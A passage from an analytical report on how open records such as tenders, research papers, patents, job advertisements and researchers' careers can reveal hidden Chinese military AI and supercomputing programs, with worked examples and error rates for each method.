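Chinese military units often appear in public under a five-digit cover number. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in May 2025* (2025) gives the example of Unit 32145, which is the 161st Air Assault Brigade, and notes that Chinese military articles generally don't print a unit's true designation. Analysts can't tell what a unit does from its number alone, so they compile tables that pair numbers with names and places. The software can tolerate spelling mistakes in company names, but it must match unit numbers exactly because a single different digit means a different unit. Unit 00417 isn't in any table, so the delivery address and phone number are the only clues to its identity.

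Company names cause different problems. Qi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains*, tested software that groups the names of one company across languages and scripts. Like most such systems, it first picks out pairs of names that might match and then decides which do. Improving the first stage raised the share of true pairs it found from 54 to 77 percent, but the share of true pairs that ended up in the same group rose only from 32.5 to 33.3 percent. The second stage, which the researchers had deliberately left unchanged, rejected almost all of the new pairs. Retraining it too might have improved the groups more, but the test shows why analysts should measure the final groups and not just one stage.

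A false match can do more damage than a missed one. If software wrongly links one record in a group of 30 to one in a group of 20, and then merges the groups, it creates 600 false pairs. To limit this, Qi and colleagues merged two groups only if no name in one looked clearly incompatible with a name in the other.

Subsidiaries with unrelated names are the hardest to match to their parent companies. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, built a test from US government contracts, whose suppliers must declare their ultimate parent company. The best matching method found every parent whose name was identical to the subsidiary's and about half of those that shared a distinctive word with it. It found only 4.2 percent of the parents with unrelated names.

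Most of those links were lost before the matching began. About 100,000 companies make some five billion possible pairs, so software normally compares only the pairs that a quick preliminary search finds plausible. Gupta tried seven kinds of preliminary search, and together they missed 93.2 percent of the links between unrelated names, which a better matching model could not recover because it would never receive those pairs.

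The remedy is outside information, mainly company registries and corporate filings. When the Georgetown team assigned subsidiaries to the parent companies named on the subsidiaries' websites, the number of organizations with at least two military AI contracts fell from 439 to 338. But registries contain errors too. Gupta compared two official sources for the same US registrations, and they listed substantively different parents for 18.5 percent of the 248 companies checked. A company that wants to hide its owner can also register under a nominee.

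In the example, an award notice appears two months after the tender and names Blue Kite Trading as the winner. A registry shows that Blue Kite belongs to Lantern Cloud, which builds data centers. Comparing the two names would not have revealed this link.

### Linking the records

The system stores all this as a graph, whose points are people, organizations, addresses and documents, and whose lines are the connections between them. The tender is linked to 12 Songhe Road, the address that the Songhe Institute gives in Wang Wei's paper. The tender's phone number also appears in a job advertisement from three weeks earlier, in which the institute sought engineers with experience in "distributed training of large models". These links connect the tender, the paper and the job advertisement, although no organization's name appears in all three.

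Connections like these are easy to overrate. An office park may have sixty tenants at one address, and a purchasing agent's phone number may appear in hundreds of unrelated tenders. Systems should therefore give less weight to an address or phone number that many organizations use.

Copies can also mislead analysts, because five websites that repost one notice provide only one piece of evidence. When Fukada and Mizuno ran their language model on complete web pages, 71 percent of the relationships it extracted were duplicates. They stored the source of every relationship and graded the type of website it came from, so that a reviewer could check it. Analysts can measure the error at this step by trying to confirm a random sample of relationships from the original documents.

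### Two ways to rank

Banks look for money laundering partly by adding up red flags. A customer gets points for several cash deposits just under the reporting limit and more points for sudden transfers abroad. If the total is high enough, an investigator visits the customer. The same method would work for tenders. The tender and the points in this table are fictitious, and a score of 8 or more sends a case to an analyst.

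| Red flag | Points | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has no known AI work | 2 | The unit is new, or nobody has identified it |
| The order is for more than 100 AI chips | 3 | Weather forecasting or engineering simulation |
| The notice vanished within a week | 1 | The website removes old notices |
| The address matches a paper on training large models | 2 | Several organizations use the site |
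| The phone number matches an advertisement for large-model engineers | 3 | A shared purchasing office |
| **Total** | **11** | |

An analyst can see exactly why the tender scored 11 and dispute any line of the table. But the points are guesses, and adding them up makes sense only if each flag brings new information. The address and the phone number may both reflect a single fact, such as a shared campus. People can also avoid red flags once they know about them, a criticism that Babarytskyi and colleagues mention when discussing corruption indicators. For example, if Unit 00417 had bought its servers in eight orders of five, no order would have exceeded 40 chips.

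Alternatively, a model can learn the weights from past cases. Given enough confirmed examples, it can find combinations that no analyst would think of. In the Ukrainian study, the researchers compared a trained model with fixed statistical rules by average precision, which reaches 1 when every real case ranks above every other item. The trained model scored 0.81 and the best rule 0.51. But a language model had produced the labels, and when the researchers used a person's corrections to some of them, the trained model's advantage shrank to 0.09, too little to rule out chance.

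The team was searching for strange food prices, a fairly common problem, and had 54 positive examples. Even with these, an early version of the model rated a product at twelve times the usual price as less suspicious than products with much smaller deviations. The researchers had to add a rule that a larger deviation can never make a product less suspicious.

There are almost no confirmed hidden AI programs to learn from. Even if there were five, a model with 19 features, like the Ukrainian one, could rank them all at the top using countless different sets of weights, and the data could not show which set would also find a sixth. The five would also be unrepresentative, because they would all be programs that had been discovered.

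Analysts could train a model on examples more plentiful than confirmed hidden programs, such as known military AI contractors or companies on the Entity List, but it would then learn to find companies similar to those. Detectors of unusual patterns, like the C4ADS autoencoder, can work without confirmed cases but also flag harmless oddities. For now, trained models are better suited to the earlier steps, such as recognizing AI-related text or matching names, where people can label thousands of examples. An open list of red flags is easier to defend as the basis for the final ranking.

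### Human review

The software's verdict can mislead the analyst who reviews its results. Babarytskyi and colleagues had their sample labeled twice, once with an earlier system's decisions visible and once without, and the labelers confirmed more of the system's flags when they could see its decisions. It is therefore better to show reviewers the original document before the score. Mixing in some unmarked low-ranked cases would also show whether reviewers are just approving whatever reaches them, and might turn up cases that the ranking missed.

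For the invented tender, the reviewer opens the archived page in Chinese and confirms the 320 chips and the budget of 80 million yuan. The reviewer then searches for other organizations at 12 Songhe Road and finds a military weather center, which could well use such servers for forecasting. The phone number belongs to a purchasing office that serves the entire site. The matches with the paper and the job advertisement therefore show only that the institute and the buyer are neighbors. Without those two flags, the score falls from 11 to 6, below the threshold.

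But the weather center is only a possible explanation, and the institute next door is hiring people to train large models. A maintenance contract naming the department that runs the servers would settle the question, so the reviewer sets an alert for new notices from the same address.

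## What can research papers and patents reveal?

Researchers publish to convince other specialists, who won't trust a result unless they know what equipment produced it and at what scale. Journals and funders also require authors to list their affiliations and grants. A paper therefore usually contains facts that have little to do with its subject but are often the most useful ones to an analyst looking for hidden programs.

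### Reading a paper for its side details

*BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo et al., 2026) presents software for training very large language models. Many such models consist of hundreds of small sub-networks called experts, and each fragment of text passes through only a few of them. When too many fragments go to the same experts, the chips that hold those experts run out of memory and the training run crashes. The solution interests mainly engineers, but Zhai and colleagues had to describe their experiments to prove that it worked.

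| Part of the paper | What Zhai and colleagues disclose | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Training models with up to 1.04 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) | Add the group to a list of those working at this scale |
| Affiliations | Two Beijing universities, a company called Qingcheng.AI, and one author with no affiliation | Look for the company's contracts and customers |
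| Funding | A national "major project" on new-generation AI, with its grant number | Search for other papers under the same grant |
| Hardware | 12,288 chips, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 480 trillion operations a second | Estimate the size of the cluster and narrow down the chip |
| Model design | An adaptation of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai | Look for links to Z.ai |

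The last row points to a possible overlap in authorship. The GLM-4.5 report, which Zhai and colleagues cite, lists a "J. Zhai" and an "M. Zhai" among its many authors, and *BaGuaLu-2* lists Jidong Zhai and Mingshu Zhai. Matching initials prove little on their own, but a coincidence is less likely when both names appear in one list.

Zhai and colleagues call the chip only "our vendor's GPU". Its specifications rule out the obvious American candidates. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and about twice the chip's speed, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes and less than a third of the chip's speed. The chip is therefore probably Chinese, and an analyst with Chinese manufacturers' data sheets might be able to identify it.

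The chips in the test have a combined peak speed of about 5.9 billion billion operations a second, roughly equal to 6,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has about 250 times as much computing power. Zhai and colleagues mention seeing the memory problem on clusters of "tens of thousands" of chips, so they may have worked on larger machines than the one in their test, though they may have used the phrase loosely.

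### Sorting 260 million papers

No one can read every paper this closely, so software has to pick out the relevant ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown institute that studied Chinese military contracts, runs one of the largest systems for this. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

The system merges six databases into a collection of more than 260 million publications. Many papers appear in several databases, so it treats two records as one paper if they have the same title, abstract, reference list or DOI (a permanent identifier) and also match on at least one other detail, such as the year or the authors' surnames.

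CSET trained a language model to recognize papers on AI or cybersecurity, using preprints from arXiv, where authors and editors tag each paper by subject. The tags don't cover some newer subjects, so for these CSET used a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. CSET prompted it to summarize each paper's title and abstract in a sentence, then used a second prompt to have it decide from the summary whether the work concerned the development of large language models, the design and manufacture of chips, or neither. The researchers then labeled a random sample by hand to evaluate the results.

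| Subject | Papers found, 2010 onward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | 80% | 75% |
| Development of large language models | 58,764 | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and manufacture | 1,198,381 | 86% | 73% |

At these rates, about 7,000 of the language-model papers are false positives, and the chip search missed about 380,000 papers. The perfect recall in the second row is uncertain, since papers on developing language models are rare and the test sample may have contained few of them.

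Better training labels make classifiers more accurate. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) had OpenAI's GPT models label papers, then trained a classifier on those labels. It reached 82 percent accuracy, nine points more than a classifier trained on the arXiv tags. Newer language models would probably improve on all these figures.

The system's limited language coverage is a bigger problem for this kind of monitoring. Aiken and colleagues classified only English-language publications. CSET's earlier comparison of ways to find AI research did not directly test keyword searches on papers in Chinese. A map of world AI research that looks complete could easily omit a military engineer who publishes only in Chinese journals.

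CSET also groups papers into clusters by their citations. This can catch relevant papers that avoid the usual vocabulary, because they still tend to cite the same earlier work. To label a cluster, CSET calculates the share of its papers that concern AI. It advises analysts to trust that share only if the classifier could judge at least half of the papers.

CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* describes a procedure based on these clusters. The procedure starts with an organization's papers, finds the clusters they belong to, and selects the most important clusters for people to examine. CSET designed it to help organizations follow their own fields, but an analyst could also start with the papers of an institute under suspicion.

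### China's missing supercomputers

The strongest example of papers revealing something that official records left out involves supercomputers. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. To enter, an operator runs a standard calculation called Linpack and submits the result, so the list leaves out any machine whose operator doesn't submit one. The fastest machines now exceed one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second), which equals 1,000 petaflops.

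The trade site HPCwire, as relayed by DatacenterDynamics, reported that Chinese operators provisionally entered two new machines in 2019, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, and withdrew them before publication. Either would have ranked first. Jon Peddie Research (2026) notes that China then submitted no Linpack results for years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* reports that some observers suspected the operators wanted to protect their suppliers from US sanctions. The operators had reason to worry, because in 2019 the United States had added to its Entity List a joint venture that licensed processor designs to a Chinese supercomputer maker.

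Scientists who used the new machines kept publishing. In August 2021, the physics paper *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* described the processor of a new Sunway supercomputer. The processor has 390 cores (the units that do the calculating) in six groups, each with one core for management and 64 for computation. That October, The Next Platform reported that China had two exascale machines. A month later David Kahaner, who founded the Asian Technology Information Program, said at a conference that the Sunway machine, OceanLight, sustained about 1.05 exaflops with a theoretical peak of about 1.3, and that the other, Tianhe-3, sustained 1.3 with a peak of 1.7.

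The AI evidence came in April 2022. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) described the predecessor of Zhai and colleagues' software running on more than 37 million Sunway cores, or about 95,000 processors with 390 cores each. The paper reported that the system could train models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over one exaflop, using the faster, less exact arithmetic common in AI, and that it had the "capability" to train models with 174 trillion.

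At one exaflop, a machine could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in under four days. Ma and colleagues had therefore disclosed a computer with serious potential for AI, which its owners had kept off the main public ranking. They had not disclosed a finished model with 174 trillion parameters, although the South China Morning Post reported that the team had used the machine "to train" one. Training speed can be tested in a short run, without the very long run and huge amount of text that a useful model needs.

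Later papers allow a check on the machine's size. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, used a Sunway machine to simulate burning rocket fuel. They used 98,304 nodes and 38.3 million cores, which is 390 cores per node and matches the 2021 description of the processor. They also reached 439 petaflops, which they give as 32.3 percent of the theoretical peak. The peak is therefore about 1.36 exaflops, close to Kahaner's figure. (The match is only approximate, since Guo and colleagues used less exact arithmetic for this measurement than Linpack requires.)

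In one sentence of the same paper, Guo and colleagues swap the best results of two supercomputers, China's Sunway machine and Japan's Fugaku. The abstract and the results table are correct, but a program that extracted facts sentence by sentence could attribute the Sunway machine's result to Fugaku.

Research papers had made it possible to reasonably estimate the performance of China's new supercomputers, even without Linpack results. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of TOP500, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that without those results the machines' performance "remains a mystery", but this was true only of their exact ranking.

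Guo and colleagues also mention an "LS pilot system" with a processor called LX2. Ten months later, a Chinese machine called LineShine, built from LX2 processors, entered the TOP500 ranking in first place with 2.198 exaflops, according to *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026). The shared chip name makes it very likely that "LS" meant LineShine, so a careful reader could have anticipated the machine. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still absent from the ranking. Kahaner's figures would put both in the top five, but TOP500 (2026) announced that the top ten in November 2026 was the same as in June.

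This case is limited evidence, partly because the owners were hardly trying to hide the machines from everyone. Chinese researchers entered results from OceanLight for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, and The Next Platform suggests that China made sure the machines became known in other ways too. The owners were willing to let scientists publish these papers, but a secret military machine might have had none.

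TOP500 is a poor guide to AI capacity. LineShine ranked first on it but only fourth on a test closer to AI work. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place did not make it the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). Zhai and colleagues' 12,288 chips ran at about two exaflops in AI training, roughly double the speed Ma and colleagues reported, with about an eighth as many processors.

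### Military researchers who publish

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a language model for military use. They had adapted Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024).

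The researchers trained Meta's model further on 100,000 military dialogue records, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta replied that military use broke its terms, but it had little control over a model anyone could download.

ChatBIT was a small model even for its time. The paper on it had been public for more than four months when Reuters reported on it in November. The delay came from finding and reading the paper, which better software could speed up.

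Later searches covered far more material. In July 2026 Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published a review of dozens of Chinese papers on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Reuters checked that material and added about two dozen military-linked cases of its own, bringing the total to more than 80 papers and patents, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

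A paper by researchers in PLA Unit 96941 shows why a military unit would want to use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The researchers needed software to summarize military computer code but considered outside AI services unsuitable for classified material. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and used them to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) apparently describes the same paper and quotes its finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision.

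The two accounts disagree about who did the work. Reuters calls Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, but Cheung suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because cover numbers that begin with 96 go to that service. The paper is good evidence of what the researchers built but weak evidence of which part of the military wanted it.

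Other papers concern equipment. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone even when communications were cut. In a 2026 study, researchers at the Academy of Military Science did the same for target recognition in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

Funding notes sometimes reveal a purpose that a paper's title leaves out. A group from two military universities and an undisclosed PLA unit published a paper on attacking models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. Its funding came from a project on securing military data during collection and circulation. Cheung infers that the PLA wants distilled models good enough to control all its own data and algorithms. The project's title shows that the work had military funding, but it can't support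 such a broad conclusion.

Cheung's review also shows how easily such evidence gets mixed up. Three of its endnotes appear to be switched. The note for an experiment that hid commands in pictures of tanks and warships, for example, cites a paper on watermarks. Anyone who relied on the notes without opening the papers would accuse the wrong researchers.

Neither search measured how common this work is, because the searchers looked for distillation and counted what they found. Cheung estimates that Chinese military journals publish one to two years after the work, and describes the results as a floor for China's capabilities. That is fair, but the papers don't show how far China's actual capabilities exceed that floor. The papers describe small models for particular tasks, and the American models they relied on, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were well behind the frontier by the time Cheung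 wrote.

### Patents

Patents may reveal more technical detail than papers, because an applicant has to describe an invention well enough for another specialist to reproduce it. The description normally becomes public only after an 18-month delay, although applicants in China can ask for earlier publication. In the United States, an applicant who doesn't seek protection abroad can keep the application unpublished until the patent office grants the patent.

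Governments can also stop publication altogether. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Several thousand are in force at any time.

China has a separate system for defence patents. A special office examines inventions with military uses, and the patents it grants stay secret. The ordinary patent office forwards any such applications it receives to the special office. Inventions that the state has classified as top secret can't receive even a defence patent.

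Chinese military universities file many ordinary patents, which help connect inventors with institutions and subjects. But these patents cover what someone considered safe to publish, and they don't show that anyone built the inventions. A lack of patents is even weaker evidence, because a developer may gain more from keeping a training method secret than from patenting it. Companies run these methods inside their own data centers, where a rival's infringement would be hard to detect.

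### Testing for silence

Software can watch thousands of institutes for the kind of gap that Flyorov noticed, but it will find many that mean nothing.

Suppose an institute publishes an average of 10 papers a quarter. If the papers appear independently and at a steady rate, the number in any quarter follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind. The chance of exactly *k* papers is e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / *k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k* (with 0! equal to 1). The chance of 2 or fewer is the sum for 0, 1 and 2 papers:

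e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 50) ≈ 0.0000454 × 61 ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28 percent.

A drop in output that has a 0.0028 probability of occurring by chance in a given quarter would be striking at a single institute. But if software monitors 5,000 such institutes, about 14 (0.0028 × 5,000) would show a drop that large each quarter by chance. That would produce about 55 false alarms a year even if none of the institutes had a hidden program.

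Real institutes publish less regularly than this, because papers bunch around conference deadlines and special issues, and a large project may produce six at once. Suppose the average is still 10 but the variance, a measure of spread, is 30 instead of the Poisson model's 10. The negative binomial distribution, a common model for bunched counts, then gives a 4.5 percent chance of 2 or fewer papers. An analyst can reduce false alarms by requiring two low quarters in a row.

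| Rule for an alarm | Expected false alarms among 5,000 institutes, steady output | Same, bunched output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer papers in one quarter | 14 | 226 |
| 2 or fewer papers in each of two successive quarters | 0.04 | 10 |

The second row assumes that one quarter has no effect on the next. But a slow period often continues, so the true numbers would be higher.

The stricter rule also misses more real cases. Suppose half of an institute's researchers move to secret work and its average falls from 10 papers a quarter to 5. Under the Poisson model, the chance of 2 or fewer papers in a given quarter is only 12 percent. The chance of two such quarters in a row is below 2 percent, so the test works well only when nearly everyone stops publishing.

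An analyst could track one subject instead of the institute's whole output, since a secret project would probably take people from particular specialties. But there would be fewer papers to count. A group that averages two papers a quarter will publish none in about 14 percent of quarters, so a gap has to last much longer before it is evidence of anything. Looking for a drop in papers on the same subject at several institutes at once is more promising, and closer to what Flyorov did.

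If papers take one to two years to appear, researchers who join a secret project today will seem active until their earlier work has all been published. A sudden gap in publications may also come from the database, particularly now that foreign users have lost access to some Chinese collections. Analysts can check for this by seeing whether papers from other institutes in the same database also stopped appearing that month.

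### Companies that keep their research to themselves

Frontier AI companies have withheld research for commercial reasons for several years. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of the technical report, citing competition as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

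What developers disclose affects what other researchers can study. In October 2026 Zhai and colleagues compared the designs of five recent mixture-of-experts models, all of which anyone could download. The comparison left out the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, presumably because outsiders don't know how many experts or parameters those models have.

Commercial secrecy also makes accusations hard to settle. In July 2026 the Trump administration alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot denied this and credited proprietary innovations. Outsiders can't test that explanation without the details, and a company with a real innovation has as much reason to withhold them as one that copied.

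Universities can also publish less for commercial reasons, when companies hire their researchers. A department that loses its language-model group to a start-up may trigger the same alert as one that loses it to the military. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out where the researchers went.

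## What can job advertisements and researchers' movements reveal?

When a group of researchers stops publishing, career records can sometimes show where its members went, and job advertisements can show which employers were looking for similar researchers. Employers advertise before the work starts, so an advertisement may describe a program that has not yet bought chips or published papers.

### Details in a job advertisement

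An employer has to describe a job in enough detail to attract the right applicants, and those details can also help an analyst.

| Detail | Example | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | "Distributed training", which means splitting one training run across many chips | The employer trains large models | A cloud company supports customers who do |
| Hardware | Experience with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software | The employer has Nvidia chips | Many AI engineers learned on CUDA, so recruiters ask for it by habit |
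| Site | A small town with a power station and no AI companies | A new data center | The town subsidizes offices |
| Clearance or nationality rules | Only US citizens with a security clearance may apply | Work for the military or an intelligence agency | Export rules lead some civilian manufacturers to restrict posts too |
| Number of posts | Forty a month instead of five | A new project | The whole market is growing |

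Each of these details is weak evidence alone, but few ordinary employers need all of them at once. An army institute would deserve a closer look if it were hiring distributed-training engineers for a remote site and accepting only citizens who pass a security check.

Software can extract these details much as it does from tenders. It first has to remove duplicates, because employers repost jobs they haven't filled, and ten copies of one vacancy look like a burst of hiring.

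To judge whether a burst is real, an analyst has to compare it with the employer's usual hiring and with the market. Suppose an institute normally advertises 6 AI posts a month and then advertises 18. If posts appear independently, the chance of 18 or more is about 1 in 18,000. But if all AI employers have doubled their advertising, the expected number is 12, and the chance rises to about 1 in 16. Among 5,000 such institutes, more than 300 would then reach 18 by chance.

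### What Chinese advertisements showed

The largest published study of this kind on AI hiring in China comes from CSET and AMPLYFI, a British machine-learning company. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022) uses 6.8 million different advertisements that crawlers collected from four Chinese job boards in the first half of 2021. The team labeled about 5,500 of them by hand to train and check a classifier, which sorted the rest by occupation. The classifier put about 955,000 in technical occupations that could contribute to AI.

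In *Assessing China's AI Workforce*, Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise (2023) found 58,229 technical job advertisements that contained at least one AI keyword. They searched these for advertisements placed by the PLA or by 13 universities with defence ties that were on the US Entity List, and found two from the PLA and 79 from the universities.

Both PLA posts were at a research institute in Nanjing, one for an engineer to write software that detects and tracks objects in video and the other for an aircraft designer to work on drones. The institute's description of itself was more revealing than the posts. It had more than ten laboratories for subjects such as drones, small jet engines, laser communications and combat simulation, and it supplied the army, navy, air force and police.

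The university advertisements show why analysts need good lists of subsidiaries. A search limited to the main campuses would have found only six of the 79. Beihang University in Beijing placed 30, all for research institutes in other cities, including 14 in Kunming, about 2,000 kilometers away.

Two advertisements out of 58,229 can't measure the PLA's demand for AI engineers. Peterson and colleagues think the PLA recruits mainly through other channels, such as defence job boards, university fairs and internal transfers. They also didn't search for China's state-owned defence companies, which build much of its military equipment.

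The data has other gaps that would matter in a search for a frontier program. About 95 percent of the advertisements came from a single job board, 51Job, partly because other boards were better at blocking crawlers. Most of the jobs were junior, and only about 800 of the AI advertisements mentioned a PhD. Gehlhaus and colleagues suggest that employers find more experienced people through referrals and university partnerships. The keyword list included "robotics", which appeared in about a third of the AI advertisements, but had no term for large language models, which few employers were asking about in 2021.

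The team also collected the advertisements only once, so neither study could measure a change in hiring. A sudden burst of hiring is probably the most useful signal that advertisements could provide, but this dataset can't show how well it works.

Job advertisements are more useful when combined with other records. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses them alongside procurement documents, company filings and tests of Chinese language models to study how China automates censorship and surveillance. A tender can show that an agency wants a censorship system, and a supplier's advertisements can show what staff it needs to build one. This approach works best when the analyst already knows which agency or company to examine.

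### Following people between employers

Papers list their authors' affiliations, so a researcher's papers can serve as a rough employment history. Such histories can go back decades and cover most countries. But they stop when the researcher stops publishing, and a paper may appear a year or more after its author has changed jobs.

Professional networking sites are quicker and include engineers who never publish. CSET's *识别人工智能开发人员* ("Identifying AI Developers") used records of this kind from Lightcast, a labor-market data company, to identify AI developers in the United States. Each profile contained a worker's education, past jobs and skills. Western sites cover China much less well, because LinkedIn closed its main Chinese service in 2021 and many Chinese professionals use a local rival, Maimai. An employer can also give staff false names or forbid them to post profiles.

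Conferences provide another source. MacroPolo, a former Chicago think tank, built its Global AI Talent Tracker from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where each author had studied and where they worked. A conference's program also shows who was due to speak. However, organizers rarely publish full attendee lists, and a researcher may stay away because of a visa problem or a small travel budget.

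Governments have sometimes published the names of scientists they recruited. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered money and posts to researchers who moved from abroad, and universities used to announce their recruits. Chinese institutions largely stopped in 2018, when US investigators became interested in the names. Even the old lists show only whom the government wanted to attract, and most of those people did ordinary research.

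### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The best-known study of AI researchers' careers is about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model caused American technology shares to fall in January 2025. DeepSeek published the names of several hundred contributors, which makes it a good test of how much their careers can reveal, even though it is not a hidden program.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five major papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, the open research index. They found usable profiles for 211 people and at least one affiliation for 201. The Hoover Institution, which had published the study with a Stanford institute, released their update in June 2026.

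| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now produce frontier AI researchers without much help from American universities. In the first study, 197 of the 201 authors had worked or studied at a Chinese institution. Of the 49 with an American affiliation, 31 had it for only one year, and seven moved from China to the United States and stayed.

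They also disputed the common view that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced people. The 31 authors who had contributed to all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the authors OpenAI credited on its o1 model. (The update gives the earlier DeepSeek figure as roughly 700, without explaining the difference.)

Some of the career histories are almost certainly wrong. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, a blog post from around the time of R1's release, used personal websites and professional profiles to check where leading contributors had studied. Several of its entries conflict with the OpenAlex data.

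| Researcher | Career according to Zegart and Johnston | Education according to College Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder | Repeated moves between China and the United States | Two degrees from Zhejiang University |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an optics society | University of Science and Technology of China, then a PhD at Tsinghua |
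| Peiyi Wang | Moved to the United States and stayed | Tianjin University, then a PhD at Peking University |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Began in the United States and moved to China | Two degrees from Peking University |

A list of degrees can leave out a short visit abroad, but it is less likely to leave out eight years at American institutions. OpenAlex most likely merged people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a charity for infants, which are unlikely affiliations for so many language-model engineers. In *Significant errors in author information*, Augustyn (2026) reports a similar case in which OpenAlex seemed to have combined an author with a biomedical researcher.

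These errors probably strengthen the study's main finding. A foreign namesake makes a researcher who never left China look well traveled, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers is likely higher than 55 percent. College Towns found where 12 of R1's 18 core contributors were educated, and all 12 had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. Liang had told an interviewer that nobody on the team behind an earlier model, V2, had returned from overseas.

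The same errors undermine another of the study's findings, that the authors with American experience were the most accomplished. A merged profile combines the addresses and citations of two or more people. Merging would therefore create a group of researchers who seem both more international and more successful than their colleagues, even if no such group existed.

Contributor lists may be more useful than researchers' careers to someone looking for a hidden program. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 148 people for research and engineering, 30 for data labeling, 17 for business and compliance, and two with mixed roles. These figures give a rough idea of how many people a nearly frontier model required in 2024.

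An analyst could also watch for names that disappear from later papers, but this can miss departures because DeepSeek still credits at least some people after they leave. College Towns lists Fuli Luo among the R1 contributors who had already left, yet Luo is one of the 31 people credited on all five papers.

Coverage also got worse as the company grew. Zegart and Johnston knew the affiliations of 90 percent of the authors in 2025 but only 76 percent in 2026. In the first study, the people with profiles but no known affiliations averaged about four papers, so they were probably junior. A hidden program that hired graduates straight from university would leave hardly any career records to follow.

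### Limits on foreign travel

In 2026 China began to restrict foreign travel by leading AI researchers at private companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the controls began at DeepSeek and that top researchers elsewhere were now being asked to hand their passports to their employers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people doing important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel. Its sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

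China later introduced formal rules, including regulations that took effect on 1 July and restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, the government has also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and might endanger China's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that the terms were vague and that outsiders would learn how China uses them only from actual cases.

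In late September the controls expanded to include family members. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even a short trip abroad. The requirement was not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone under restriction. Officials planned to add more people over time.

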